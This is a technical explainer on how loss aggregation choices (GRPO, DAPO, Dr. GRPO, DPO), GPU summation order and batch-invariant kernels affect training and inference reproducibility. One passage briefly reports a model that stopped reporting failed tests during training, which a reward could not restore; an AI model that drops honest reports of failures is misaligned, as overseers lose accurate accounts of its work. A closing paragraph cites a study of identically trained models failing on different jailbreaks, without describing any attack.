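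Training on small batches without accumulation avoids the problem on a single GPU. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* recommends this because it found that small batches train stably and perform at least as well as larger ones for the same amount of computation. With several workers, the divisor still has to be computed across all of them.

### Weighting every example equally

In a Hacker News discussion of Unsloth's post, also titled *Bugs in LLM Training*, the user xcodevn called the old behaviour a feature rather than an error, because it gave every example equal weight. Another user, oergiR, replied that weighting all tokens equally maximizes the probability of the data, while the old average in effect raises some probabilities to a power above one and others to a power below one.

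Equal weight per example is a valid objective, but the old code implemented it only when each micro-batch held one sequence. The table gives the weight of each token in four sequences, A to D, when the same batch is split into micro-batches in three ways.

| Sequence | Tokens | One batch of four | Two micro-batches (A, B and C, D) | Four micro-batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1/1000 | 1/400 | 1/400 |
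| B | 100 | 1/1000 | 1/400 | 1/400 |
| C | 100 | 1/1000 | 1/1600 | 1/400 |
| D | 700 | 1/1000 | 1/1600 | 1/2800 |

With two micro-batches, sequence C counts a quarter as much as A, which has the same length, only because C shares a micro-batch with D. To weight sequences equally, a program should divide each sequence's loss by its own length, then divide the sum of these by the number of sequences in the whole batch. Changing how the batch is split then affects only rounding.

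Even with a correct global token mean, a token counts for more in a batch with few tokens than in a batch with many. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), a study of speech models, points this out and compares the mean with a loss that always divides by the same constant. If every batch has the same number of tokens, the two losses differ only by a constant factor, which Adam mostly cancels.

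### GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO

Reinforcement learning has the same choice of divisors, and here response lengths change as the model learns. Let $\phi_{i,t}$ be the clipped PPO term for token $t$ of response $i$. GRPO, *DAPO* (2025) and Dr. GRPO combine these terms for a group of $G$ responses as follows:

$$J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_t\phi_{i,t}\qquad J_{\mathrm{DAPO}}=\frac{1}{\sum_j|y_j|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_t\phi_{i,t}\qquad J_{\mathrm{Dr.\,GRPO}}=\frac1{GL}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_t\phi_{i,t}$$

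$L$ is a constant, such as the maximum response length. If all responses have $T$ tokens, the first two divisors both equal $GT$. The third also equals $GT$ if $L=T$, and otherwise differs by a constant factor. *MiGrATe* (2025) used DAPO's divisor and expected no substantial difference from Dr. GRPO's because solution lengths varied little in its tasks.

With unequal lengths the three objectives separate. The table shows a group with one response of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, with $L=1000$.

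| | Each token of the short response | Each token of the long response | Whole short response | Whole long response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.0050 | 0.0005 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DAPO | 0.00091 | 0.00091 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Within this group, DAPO and Dr. GRPO differ only by a factor of 1.8. The difference is larger in a group with two responses of 100 tokens, where DAPO's weight per token rises to 0.005 while Dr. GRPO's stays at 0.0005.

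The name DAPO also refers to two objectives. The published formula divides by the number of tokens in each prompt's group and then averages over prompts. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes DAPO's loss as dividing by the total number of response tokens in the batch. If one prompt has two responses of 100 tokens and another has two of 1,000, the published formula gives each token a weight of 1/400 for the first prompt and 1/4000 for the second, while the batch-wide version gives every token 1/2200. The name of the aggregation setting therefore identifies the objective more reliably than the name of the method. *ARLArena* (2026) lists four settings: token-mean, seq-mean-token-mean (GRPO's rule), seq-mean-token-sum, and a normalized form of seq-mean-token-sum, which is Dr. GRPO's rule if the normalizer is constant.

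If a program applies DAPO's token mean to one response at a time, dividing by the local token count, it computes exactly GRPO's per-response mean. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives an example of how the two means differ, with losses that sum to 14 over 5 tokens in one response and to 19 over 10 tokens in another. The token mean is 33/15 = 2.2, and the per-response mean is (2.8 + 1.9)/2 = 2.35. The book warns that gradient accumulation can flip the balance between short and long responses. The loss in *Gazal-R1*, which divides by the local token count, lies between the two methods, at a point that depends on how many responses share a local batch.

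### Which divisor is biased

In the REINFORCE gradient, every token with the same advantage has the same weight, whatever the length of its response. Dividing the loss by a constant preserves this, but GRPO divides each response's loss by the response's length. With an advantage of −1, each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer therefore receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in a 100-token one. For correct answers, the reward per token is larger when the answer is short. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that the weak penalty on long wrong answers may partly explain why the responses of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept getting longer during training.

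Practical advice sometimes reverses this argument. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, says the token mean causes the length bias that Dr. GRPO was designed to remove. It recommends averaging within each response first, which is the GRPO rule that Dr. GRPO replaced.

The token mean, however, can give positive and negative advantages unequal total weight, because GRPO's advantages sum to zero over the responses in a group but not over the tokens. Suppose the short response in the table is correct and the long one is wrong, with advantages of 1 and −1. At the first update, GRPO's objective is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, while DAPO's is 0.09 − 0.91 = −0.82, so DAPO's update mostly lowers the probability of the wrong answer. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this sign-length coupling. In its runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrong responses were systematically longer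 than correct ones, and the printed loss stayed far above zero under the token mean but close to zero under the per-response mean. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the same imbalance and removes it by normalizing advantages over tokens instead of responses.

Both papers call the imbalance a bias, but the plain policy gradient also sums over tokens and so has it too. The imbalance does no harm in expectation, though it can make the gradient noisier in a finite batch. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as less biased than GRPO but with higher gradient variance. The choice between them is partly a tradeoff between lower bias and lower variance.

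### Comparisons of the divisors in training

Huang and colleagues trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems for 500 steps, changing only the divisor. They also tested their own rule, which averages over the tokens of correct and wrong responses separately, then weights each average by the number of responses in its group. The table gives the average accuracy on six benchmarks, in percent, first at the best point in training and then at the last step.

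| Training set and model | Per-response mean | Token mean | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.78, 34.46 | 35.95, 33.64 | 36.34, 34.24 |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 49.47, 44.81 | 48.76, 43.60 | 49.28, 46.95 |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.05, 31.72 | 35.39, 32.92 | 34.23, 33.19 |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 48.12, 46.14 | 48.42, 43.49 | 48.79, 46.40 |

The paper concludes that the token mean suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the per-response mean suits Qwen3-1.7B. The scores only partly support this, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished higher with the per-response mean on DAPO-17k, and Qwen3-1.7B peaked higher with the token mean on Polaris. In all four settings, accuracy fell 0.1 to 3.0 points further after its peak with the token mean than with the per-response mean. Many of the differences in these results are small enough to be ordinary variation between runs, which the table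 does not show.

Their explanation for the difference between models is that the per-response mean does the most harm when response lengths vary widely, and the token mean does the most harm when wrong answers are much longer than correct ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) independently supports the first claim. The per-response mean was unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base but stable on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Among responses to the same prompt, the standard deviation of length was 1.10 times the mean for the first model and 0.45 times the mean for the second. When lengths vary as much as they did for the first model, a few short responses have far larger weights per token than the rest. Another method that divides by response length was also unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. However, this compares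 only two models, and the Qwen runs probably used BF16 while the others used FP16, which may have contributed to the difference in stability.

*Part I* (2025), a comparison of common reinforcement-learning techniques, found a similar split between two versions of Qwen3-8B. The token mean worked better on the base model, while the per-response mean worked better in most settings on the version that had already been trained further.

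In the largest study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of divisor had a small effect. They fitted curves to the progress of long runs to estimate the pass rate that each would eventually approach. In early tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, DAPO's published per-prompt average had the highest estimate, ahead of the per-response mean and the batch-wide token mean. When they put the per-response mean into their final recipe and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours, the estimated limit stayed within 0.02 of the original recipe's, which is also their margin of error from three repeated runs, and the divisor mainly affected how quickly the model improved.

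Two smaller studies also found little benefit in accuracy. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found no clear gain from Dr. GRPO over GRPO. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), DAPO's token-level loss consistently produced longer responses, but these were not necessarily more accurate. The choice of divisor may therefore have a more visible effect on a model's style, such as response length, than on its score.

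For agents, even the term "response" is ambiguous, because one attempt at a task (a rollout) can produce several training samples. In an example from *Agent Lightning v1.0*, rollout A has samples of 50 and 100 tokens, B has three samples of 30 tokens, and C has one of 40.

| Share of the total weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Mean over samples | 33% | 50% | 17% |
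| Mean over rollouts | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Averaging over samples gives B the most weight only because its text is split into more samples, much as the faulty accumulation gave extra weight to small micro-batches. *Agent Lightning v1.0* considers averaging over tokens or rollouts sounder in theory, but found that the token mean could become unstable late in training when a batch contained many long failures. It therefore recommends the mean over rollouts.

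### Sums and means in DPO

DPO's loss has one value per pair, not per token, so its outer average divides by the number of pairs. Splitting a batch into micro-batches with equal numbers of pairs leaves the exact gradient unchanged, however long the responses are. Length enters inside the margin, where standard DPO sums the log-probabilities of a response and length-normalized DPO averages them:

$$m_{\mathrm{sum}}=\beta\left(\Delta_w-\Delta_l\right),\qquad m_{\mathrm{mean}}=\beta'\left(\frac{\Delta_w}{|y_w|}-\frac{\Delta_l}{|y_l|}\right)$$

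Here $\Delta$ is the policy's summed log-probability for a response minus the reference model's. If every response has $T$ tokens, setting $\beta'=\beta T$ makes the two losses identical. No value of $\beta'$ makes them identical when the lengths within a pair differ.

For example, a preferred response might have 100 tokens and a rejected one 1,000, with $\beta=0.1$ in the summed version and $\beta'=10$ in the averaged version. At the start of training, the summed version raises the log-probability of each preferred token and lowers that of each rejected token with the same coefficient, 0.05. The averaged version also uses 0.05 for the preferred tokens, but 0.005 for the rejected ones. The margins differ later too. If training raises the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.01, the summed margin becomes 0.1 × (1 − 10) = −0.9, while the averaged margin stays at zero.

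*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* argues that summing token log-probabilities can bias DPO towards short responses, because long responses have lower log-probabilities. That argument applies to a loss without a reference model. DPO's margin starts at zero whatever the lengths, so length matters only through changes during training. The guide also reports that averaging reduces length exploitation but can harm instruction-following, though it gives no measurements. *Tulu 3*'s section on batch aggregation sums token losses in supervised training, so it doesn't help in choosing which form of DPO to use.

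### Updating on both responses together or in turn

Gradient accumulation computes the gradients for the preferred and rejected responses at the same weights, then takes one step. A program could instead step on one response and then on the other. Shigida and Yu (2025), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Accumulation in RLHF*, worked out how the results differ. Let $L_+$ be a loss that makes preferred responses more likely and $L_-$ one that makes rejected responses less likely, with gradients $g_+$ and $g_-$ and matrices of second derivatives $H_+$ and $H_-$. In the simplest case, with plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ and one step on $L_-$ before one on $L_+$,

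$$\theta_1=\theta-\eta\,g_-(\theta)$$

$$\theta_2=\theta_1-\eta\,g_+(\theta_1)\approx\theta-\eta\,(g_-+g_+)+\eta^2H_+g_-$$

The last term appears because the first step has already changed the gradient of $L_+$. An accumulated update does not have it. If the program picks the order at random, the extra term averages to

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\left(H_+g_-+H_-g_+\right)=\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla_\theta\,(g_+\cdot g_-)$$

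Alternating updates therefore also push the weights towards places where the two gradients point in similar directions, so that learning the good responses and unlearning the bad ones interfere less. A smaller learning rate would shrink this difference relative to the main step, since halving $\eta$ halves the main step but quarters the extra term. More precise arithmetic or averaging over more samples would not remove it. For a longer sequence of $B$ alternating steps, each of size $\eta/B$, the coefficient of $\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[g_+\cdot g_-]$ is $\eta^2/(4B)$. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Accumulation* (Yu, 2025), another version of the post, calls the effect negligible for large $B$.

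The experiment in the post is suggestive at best. It trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on correct solutions to school math problems and against solutions with deliberate errors. The accumulated version soon diverged, and the alternating version did not. But the alternating run halved the learning rate instead of dividing it by $\sqrt2$ as planned, and a lower learning rate can prevent divergence even without the extra term. Both runs also used AdamW, a variant of Adam, to which the derivation doesn't apply.

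DPO does not split cleanly into two such losses, because the weight $\sigma(-m)$ depends on both responses. A step on the rejected response changes the margin, so a program that updates on the two responses in turn has to either recompute the weight before the second step or use an outdated one.

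## Summation order, batch size and parallel layout

If each token's weight doesn't depend on how a program splits the batch, the split changes only the order in which the GPU adds the terms. The runs are then mathematically equivalent, and only rounding can make their results differ.

### How a GPU splits a sum

Almost every number that a language-model layer computes is a long sum. In a matrix multiplication, for example, each output is a sum of thousands of products. A GPU kernel divides its output into blocks, called tiles, and assigns them to cores that work in parallel. If there are enough tiles to keep all the cores busy, each core computes its own sums from start to finish. Otherwise, the kernel may also split each sum across several cores and combine the partial results.

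*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how batch size can change summation order, using a row of four numbers and a GPU with two cores. If the row is alone in the batch, each core adds two of the numbers, which gives $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If the batch has four rows, each core takes two whole rows, and the same row is summed as $((a+b)+c)+d$. For 256, 1, 1 and 1 in BF16, the first order gives 258 and the second gives 256.

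With an FP32 running total, the two orders give much closer results, but rounding those results to BF16 can magnify a tiny difference. For example, totals of 256.9999 and 257.0001 become 256 and 258.

### What changes the tiling

Batch size can change the summation order because it determines the number of tiles. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives the example of a 1,024 by 1,024 output. Tiles of 128 by 128 divide it into only 64 pieces of work, too few to fill the GPU, so a library may also split the sums, which is known as split-K. A small batch can also make the library choose a different matrix instruction, which may add its terms in a different order.

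Sequence length matters in attention because each token's output is a weighted sum over all earlier tokens. During generation, the model processes one new token per request and reads the keys and values of earlier tokens from a cache. When the text is long and there are few requests, the kernel splits this sum too. For example, it might split a cache of 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 when the GPU is nearly idle, but keep it in one piece when the GPU is busy.

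The inference program can have the same effect when it reads a long prompt in chunks or reuses the cache from an earlier request that began with the same text. If a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, 128 uncached tokens fill four blocks. If 80 of those tokens are already cached and the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, the 80 cached tokens take three blocks and the 48 new ones take two, which changes the order of the sum.

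Results can also depend on automatic tuning, in which software times several tilings for a given input shape and keeps the fastest. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), which uses batch-invariant kernels to build a reference for reinforcement-learning runs, notes that changing the batch size can change which tiling is selected. Because timings fluctuate, two machines with the same GPU could also end up using different tilings.

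The number of GPUs can affect summation order under tensor parallelism, which divides each weight matrix among several GPUs. In some layers, each GPU computes complete sums for its share of the outputs, so the number of GPUs makes no difference. But in the last layer of each attention and feed-forward block, each GPU holds only part of each sum, and the GPUs add their partial results in a step called all-reduce. For example, one GPU would add eight products in sequence, while two GPUs would add four each and then combine the totals.

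Giving each GPU a complete model and part of the batch affects the forward pass in the same way as changing the batch size. Putting different layers on different GPUs does not split any sum across GPUs.

The GPU model matters because different generations have different matrix instructions. Two programs can also differ in precision or use different kernels for the same operation, and *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) distinguishes both from differences in reduction order.

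### Identical calls and changing batches

People often attribute varying outputs to GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order. This explanation applies when a kernel uses atomic additions, in which each core adds its contribution to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The hardware guarantees that all contributions are added, but not the order in which they are added, so two identical calls can give different results.

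Thinking Machines Lab showed that this does not explain the variation in language-model inference. Multiplying the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times gave identical results. But multiplying only the first of 2,048 rows by a matrix gave values that differed by as much as 1,669 from those for the same row when all 2,048 were multiplied at once. The terms in that example reach a million in size and largely cancel, which exaggerates the gap. Both calculations are repeatable, but the result for the first row changes when the other rows are included.

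A user of a busy server can't tell the two kinds of variation apart. The server batches requests that arrive together, so the batch size depends on other users' traffic, and the same request gets different rounding at different times.

| | Can identical calls differ? | Does the result depend on the batch or layout? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Normally no | Yes |
| Backward pass | Yes, if the attention kernel uses atomic additions | Yes |
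| Communication between GPUs | Depends on the method and hardware | Yes |

The forward pass normally contains no atomic additions. Libraries can avoid them cheaply, for instance by combining partial sums in a fixed order.

The backward pass of attention is the main exception. In FlashAttention, the most widely used family of attention kernels, each group of threads takes a block of keys and computes its contribution to the gradient of every query that attended to those keys. Many groups therefore add to the same query's gradient, and with atomic additions the order depends on which group finishes first. FlashAttention has a deterministic mode in which the groups add their contributions one at a time in a fixed order. *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) reports that this mode reduces throughput by up to 38% in version 3 and 25% in version 4.

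Achanta's alternative uses integers. Before summing, the kernel computes an upper bound on the sum's size and uses it to choose a fixed grid of values. It then rounds each contribution to the nearest grid point and adds the grid points as whole numbers. Integer addition is associative, so any order gives the same total, and the groups no longer have to wait for each other. On an H100 GPU, this method was up to 1.84 times as fast as FlashAttention's deterministic modes and slightly faster than the best nondeterministic kernel.

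*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes another source of run-to-run variation in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. During the backward pass, several GPUs write into the same memory buffer, and the position of each token's data depends on which GPU writes first. DeepSeek's training code fixes the token order in advance and gives each sending GPU its own buffer.

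Communication between GPUs can give the same result on every run and still depend on the layout. In the common ring version of all-reduce, GPUs pass partial sums around a circle, and different parts of the array start at different GPUs. Four GPUs might compute $((g_1+g_2)+g_3)+g_4$ for one part and $((g_2+g_3)+g_4)+g_1$ for the next. If a token's data moves to another part of the array, its values are added in a different order, which can change the sum.

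### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in Qwen3-235B by sending it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, where the program always picks the most probable token. The responses included 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

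With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical. These kernels add up the terms for each token in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Three operations in a standard transformer need them, because the others do not sum anything:

- **Normalization** divides a token's internal values by their root mean square. The kernel gives each token's whole sum to one core, even when a small batch leaves other cores idle.
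- **Matrix multiplication** uses one tile size and one instruction for every batch size, and never splits the sums. This was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, with larger losses at very small batches.
- **Attention** can't avoid splitting, because a long text with few requests would leave most of the GPU idle. The kernel instead fixes the size of the pieces and lets their number vary. A cache of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The program also writes new keys and values into the cache before the attention step, so cached and new tokens follow the same layout.

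Two widely used inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have modes built on this idea. *Vosti* (Qin, Du et al., 2026) tested whether those modes give bit-identical outputs when batch size, prompt chunking or cache reuse changes, and when a program processes tokens all at once instead of generating them one by one. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every test. With Gemma3-4B, every production mode failed at least some tests in each category. For example, vLLM's mode with FlashAttention 3 matched on 193 of 296 batch comparisons and on none of the 90 chunking comparisons.

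Part of the explanation is that some of Gemma's layers attend only to a limited window of recent tokens. FlashAttention 3 checks the longest sequence in the batch to decide whether to apply that window, and this decision also changes the tiling. A deterministic mode therefore needs testing on the model it will run. Qin and colleagues' own program passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and they used software to prove most of its design correct. The guarantee holds only for a fixed GPU type, compiler and configuration.

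### Accuracy and response length across configurations

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these differences affect benchmark results. It tested four models at temperature zero under 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table gives the standard deviation across configurations on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. For length, the standard deviation is calculated for each problem and then averaged over the problems.

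| Model | Accuracy, in points: BF16, FP16, FP32 | Length, in tokens: BF16, FP16, FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15, 5.74, 0 | 9,190, 5,990, 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60, 6.00, 0 | 9,349, 7,822, 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71, 0, 0 | 211, 48, 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92, 1.30, 0 | 119, 50, 0 |

Later papers often quote the first figure as a variation of "up to 9%", which understates the spread because the figure is a standard deviation. For 12 scores to have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst must differ by at least six problems out of 30. The small test exaggerates the spread. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviations were 1.04, 1.12 and 0.12 points.

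The two DeepSeek models vary most because they write long chains of reasoning, with many places where two tokens are almost equally likely. In one example, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% in one configuration and 46.64% and 46.65% in another, which switched the choice from "know" to "have". On MATH500, 99.6% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses differed between configurations in BF16, 86.0% in FP16 and 5.8% in FP32. The first difference came on average at token 65 in BF16, 395 in FP16 and 1,826 in FP32.

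The separate effects of the three settings are less clear. Token probabilities varied slightly less at larger batch sizes, and slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S. Using four GPUs instead of two usually increased the variation on the L40S but often decreased it on the A100. Accuracy showed none of these patterns.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation to the order in which threads happen to run, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes that passage as an example of the mistaken explanation. The experimental results don't depend on thread order being the cause. Yuan and colleagues changed the configuration every time, so a repeatable kernel whose tiling changes with the configuration would account for the results just as well.

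Higher precision also reduces the variation, but FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in BF16 and converting them to FP32 one layer at a time for computation, which used 34% less memory than full FP32. With this method, up to 3.4% of responses still diverged.

### Agreement across numbers of GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of a sum within one GPU, but tensor parallelism also divides sums between GPUs. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solve this with a fixed binary tree. Eight partial products $p_1,\dots,p_8$ always combine as

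$$\big((p_1+p_2)+(p_3+p_4)\big)+\big((p_5+p_6)+(p_7+p_8)\big)$$

A single GPU computes the whole expression. Two GPUs each compute one of the large brackets, and four GPUs each compute one pair. The all-reduce step then does the remaining additions in the same tree order. Every addition has the same inputs in all three cases, so the result is the same to the last bit.

The test used fixed random seeds and 12 configurations, combining one, two, four or eight GPUs with three batch sizes. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, ordinary BF16 inference produced 12 different responses to every problem. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced the average number of different responses per problem to 7.87, and adding the tree reduced it to exactly 1.

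The 7.87 is close to the maximum of eight different responses possible with batch-invariant kernels. Floating-point addition gives the same result for $a+b$ and $b+a$, so the order in which two GPUs' totals are added doesn't matter. With one or two GPUs, each GPU count therefore gives one response for all three batch sizes. With four or eight, the order of the all-reduce can still change with the batch, so each GPU count can give up to three responses, which brings the total to at most eight.

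Results from the tree can still differ between GPU models. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) removes these differences by building every operation from one standard multiply-and-add instruction that rounds identically on each GPU model.

### The cost of deterministic execution

Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short responses from an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with vLLM's default kernels and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. Zhang and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels and the tree together took 22% to 63% more time. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only 1.8% more latency for its own deterministic kernels.

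The largest reported slowdowns come from large models and busy servers. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode reduced throughput by up to 74%. In one case, one generation step for 32 requests took 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4, mostly because matrix multiplication was slower. The slowdown also affects every request in a batch, even if only one needs deterministic output. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that adding one deterministic request to ten ordinary ones cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%.

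Zhao and colleagues avoid most of the slowdown by keeping the fast kernels and fixing the batch shape. Most ordinary kernels give a token the same result in any position if the batch size stays the same. Their program processes each prompt alone, then always generates with 256 slots, filling empty ones with padding. It also turns off splitting in attention and uses a fixed order for all-reduce. The generation step took 32.6 milliseconds, and throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels. The method suits large offline jobs such as sampling for reinforcement learning. With a single active request, padding to more than 64 slots made it slower than the batch-invariant mode.

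Qin and colleagues' program generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the default modes of both vLLM and SGLang. The spread in these results suggests that much of the slowdown comes from kernels that nobody has optimized yet.

### What a random seed fixes

A random seed determines the output of a pseudorandom number generator. In training, it can fix the initial weights, the order of the data and the activations that dropout removes, but it doesn't affect the order in which numbers are added. At temperature zero the program doesn't use random numbers to choose tokens, so a seed could not have prevented the 80 different texts about Feynman.

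When a program samples at random, the same random number can select different tokens in different configurations. In Yuan and colleagues' example, one configuration gives the token "know" a probability of 49.75% and another gives it 46.64%. If the sampler picks "know" whenever the random number is below that probability, a draw of 0.48 selects "know" in the first configuration and another token in the second.

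If a program draws random numbers from one stream for the whole batch, a request that moves to another slot gets different numbers. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by giving every request its own generator. In Yuan and colleagues' sampling experiments, with 64 samples per AIME problem, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied more between configurations in FP32 (0.74 points) than in BF16 (0.37), although its FP32 responses had been identical at temperature zero. Different random numbers may explain this, since independent draws would produce differences of about this size.

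PyTorch has a setting that makes it avoid operations known to vary between identical calls, such as atomic additions. The setting still allows kernels that repeat exactly on identical calls but change their tiling with the batch size, and these give different results at different batch sizes.

Feng and colleagues' training runs would have differed even with a fixed seed and batch-invariant kernels. Those kernels prevent the other responses in a batch from affecting each response's forward pass, but the micro-batch size still changes how the program groups the responses' gradients when summing them.

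## How rounding differences grow into different model behaviour

Regrouping the terms of a gradient changes a single update only slightly. Whether the difference stays small depends partly on where the training data come from. In DPO, the responses exist before training starts, so the difference can affect only the weights. In on-policy training, the policy generates the responses it learns from, so a small difference in the weights can also change the data.

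### How a small difference grows

Suppose two runs train on the same fixed data in the same order, and $\delta_t$ is the difference between their weights after $t$ steps. With plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$, along a direction in which the loss has curvature $h$,

$$\delta_{t+1}\approx(1-\eta h)\,\delta_t$$

plus any new rounding error. The difference shrinks if the curvature is positive and below $2/\eta$, and grows if it is negative or above $2/\eta$. With $\eta h=0.01$, a difference falls to 5% of its size in 300 steps. With $\eta h=-0.01$, it grows twentyfold.

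In on-policy training, rounding differences can also grow through sampling, which is faster. Slightly different weights give each token a slightly different probability, so the same random number can select different tokens in the two runs. If the probabilities differ by 0.0001 at each choice, then in a batch of 32 responses with 300 tokens each, about one of the 9,600 choices will differ on average.

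When a rounding difference changes one sampled token, the rest of the response can be completely different, because every later token depends on the changed one. The response may also get a different reward, which in GRPO changes the advantages of its whole group. The two runs now compute gradients on different text, so their updates differ by much more than a rounding error. The next batch starts from a larger weight difference, so more tokens change.

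A token flipped by rounding can shift a behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. Suppose four of the eight responses to a prompt begin with a polite phrase. The context before the first token is the same for all eight, so with Dr. GRPO's advantages (the reward minus the group mean), the gradient with respect to the log-odds of the phrase is proportional to the summed advantages of the four responses that use it. If two responses are correct, one with the phrase and one without, the sum is 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0. If a flipped token causes the correct response with the phrase to fail, the sum becomes −4 × 0.125 = −0.5, and the update makes the phrase less likely.

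If the phrase has no effect on success, these pushes average to zero over many groups, but their running total drifts randomly. Once all eight responses use the phrase, or none do, the advantages sum to zero and the push disappears. The reward therefore can't restore a behaviour that the policy has stopped sampling. Feng and colleagues saw this in a programming task, where even a direct reward for reporting failed tests had no effect once the model no longer produced such reports. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) suggest that GRPO has a similar limit, because its training signal weakens when most samples choose the same answer. In their experiments on survey questions, GRPO rebalanced a model's opinions about as well as DPO, except in the most extreme case.

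### Measured sensitivity to small perturbations

To isolate the growth of a single disturbance, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained pairs of networks with the same seed, the same data order and deterministic arithmetic. Without interference, the two copies finished identical. The researchers then changed the weights of one copy slightly at a chosen step and measured the loss barrier between the final weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$:

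$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\;\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\big)-\alpha\,\ell(\theta)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\Big]$$

The loss barrier between two networks is how far the training loss $\ell$ rises along the straight line between their weights, compared with the losses at the two ends. A barrier near zero means that both runs ended in the same low-loss region.

In a small image classifier trained from random weights, changing one weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier, even though the change was smaller than ordinary hardware noise. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training, and after half the training only very large changes, about a tenth of the size of the initial weights, produced a barrier. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, so the formula for $\delta_t$ describes one step better than a whole run.

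Fine-tuning starts from trained weights and is usually far more stable than training from scratch. In one test on a larger image classifier, increasing the perturbation from 0.001% to 1% of the initial weight scale raised the final distance between the weights only from 39.4 to 40.4, and the barrier was zero in both cases. A large distance between weights is therefore weak evidence that two runs learned different things.

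The results for language models are less reassuring. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on five language tasks, and on two of them the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B on school mathematics problems, it also became less stable with longer pretraining. These were all supervised runs on fixed data, and the barrier measures loss, so it can miss differences in specific behaviours.

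*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tracks how rounding differences grow over full-scale pretraining. In two runs of a 1-billion-parameter model with the same seed, code and machine, the weights differed by 0.00025% of their size after one step and by about 2% after 100 steps. Two complete reruns on the same type of GPU ended 93.5% as far apart as runs with different seeds. Fixing the data and seed does not stop two runs from drifting apart if they start from random weights and train for long enough.

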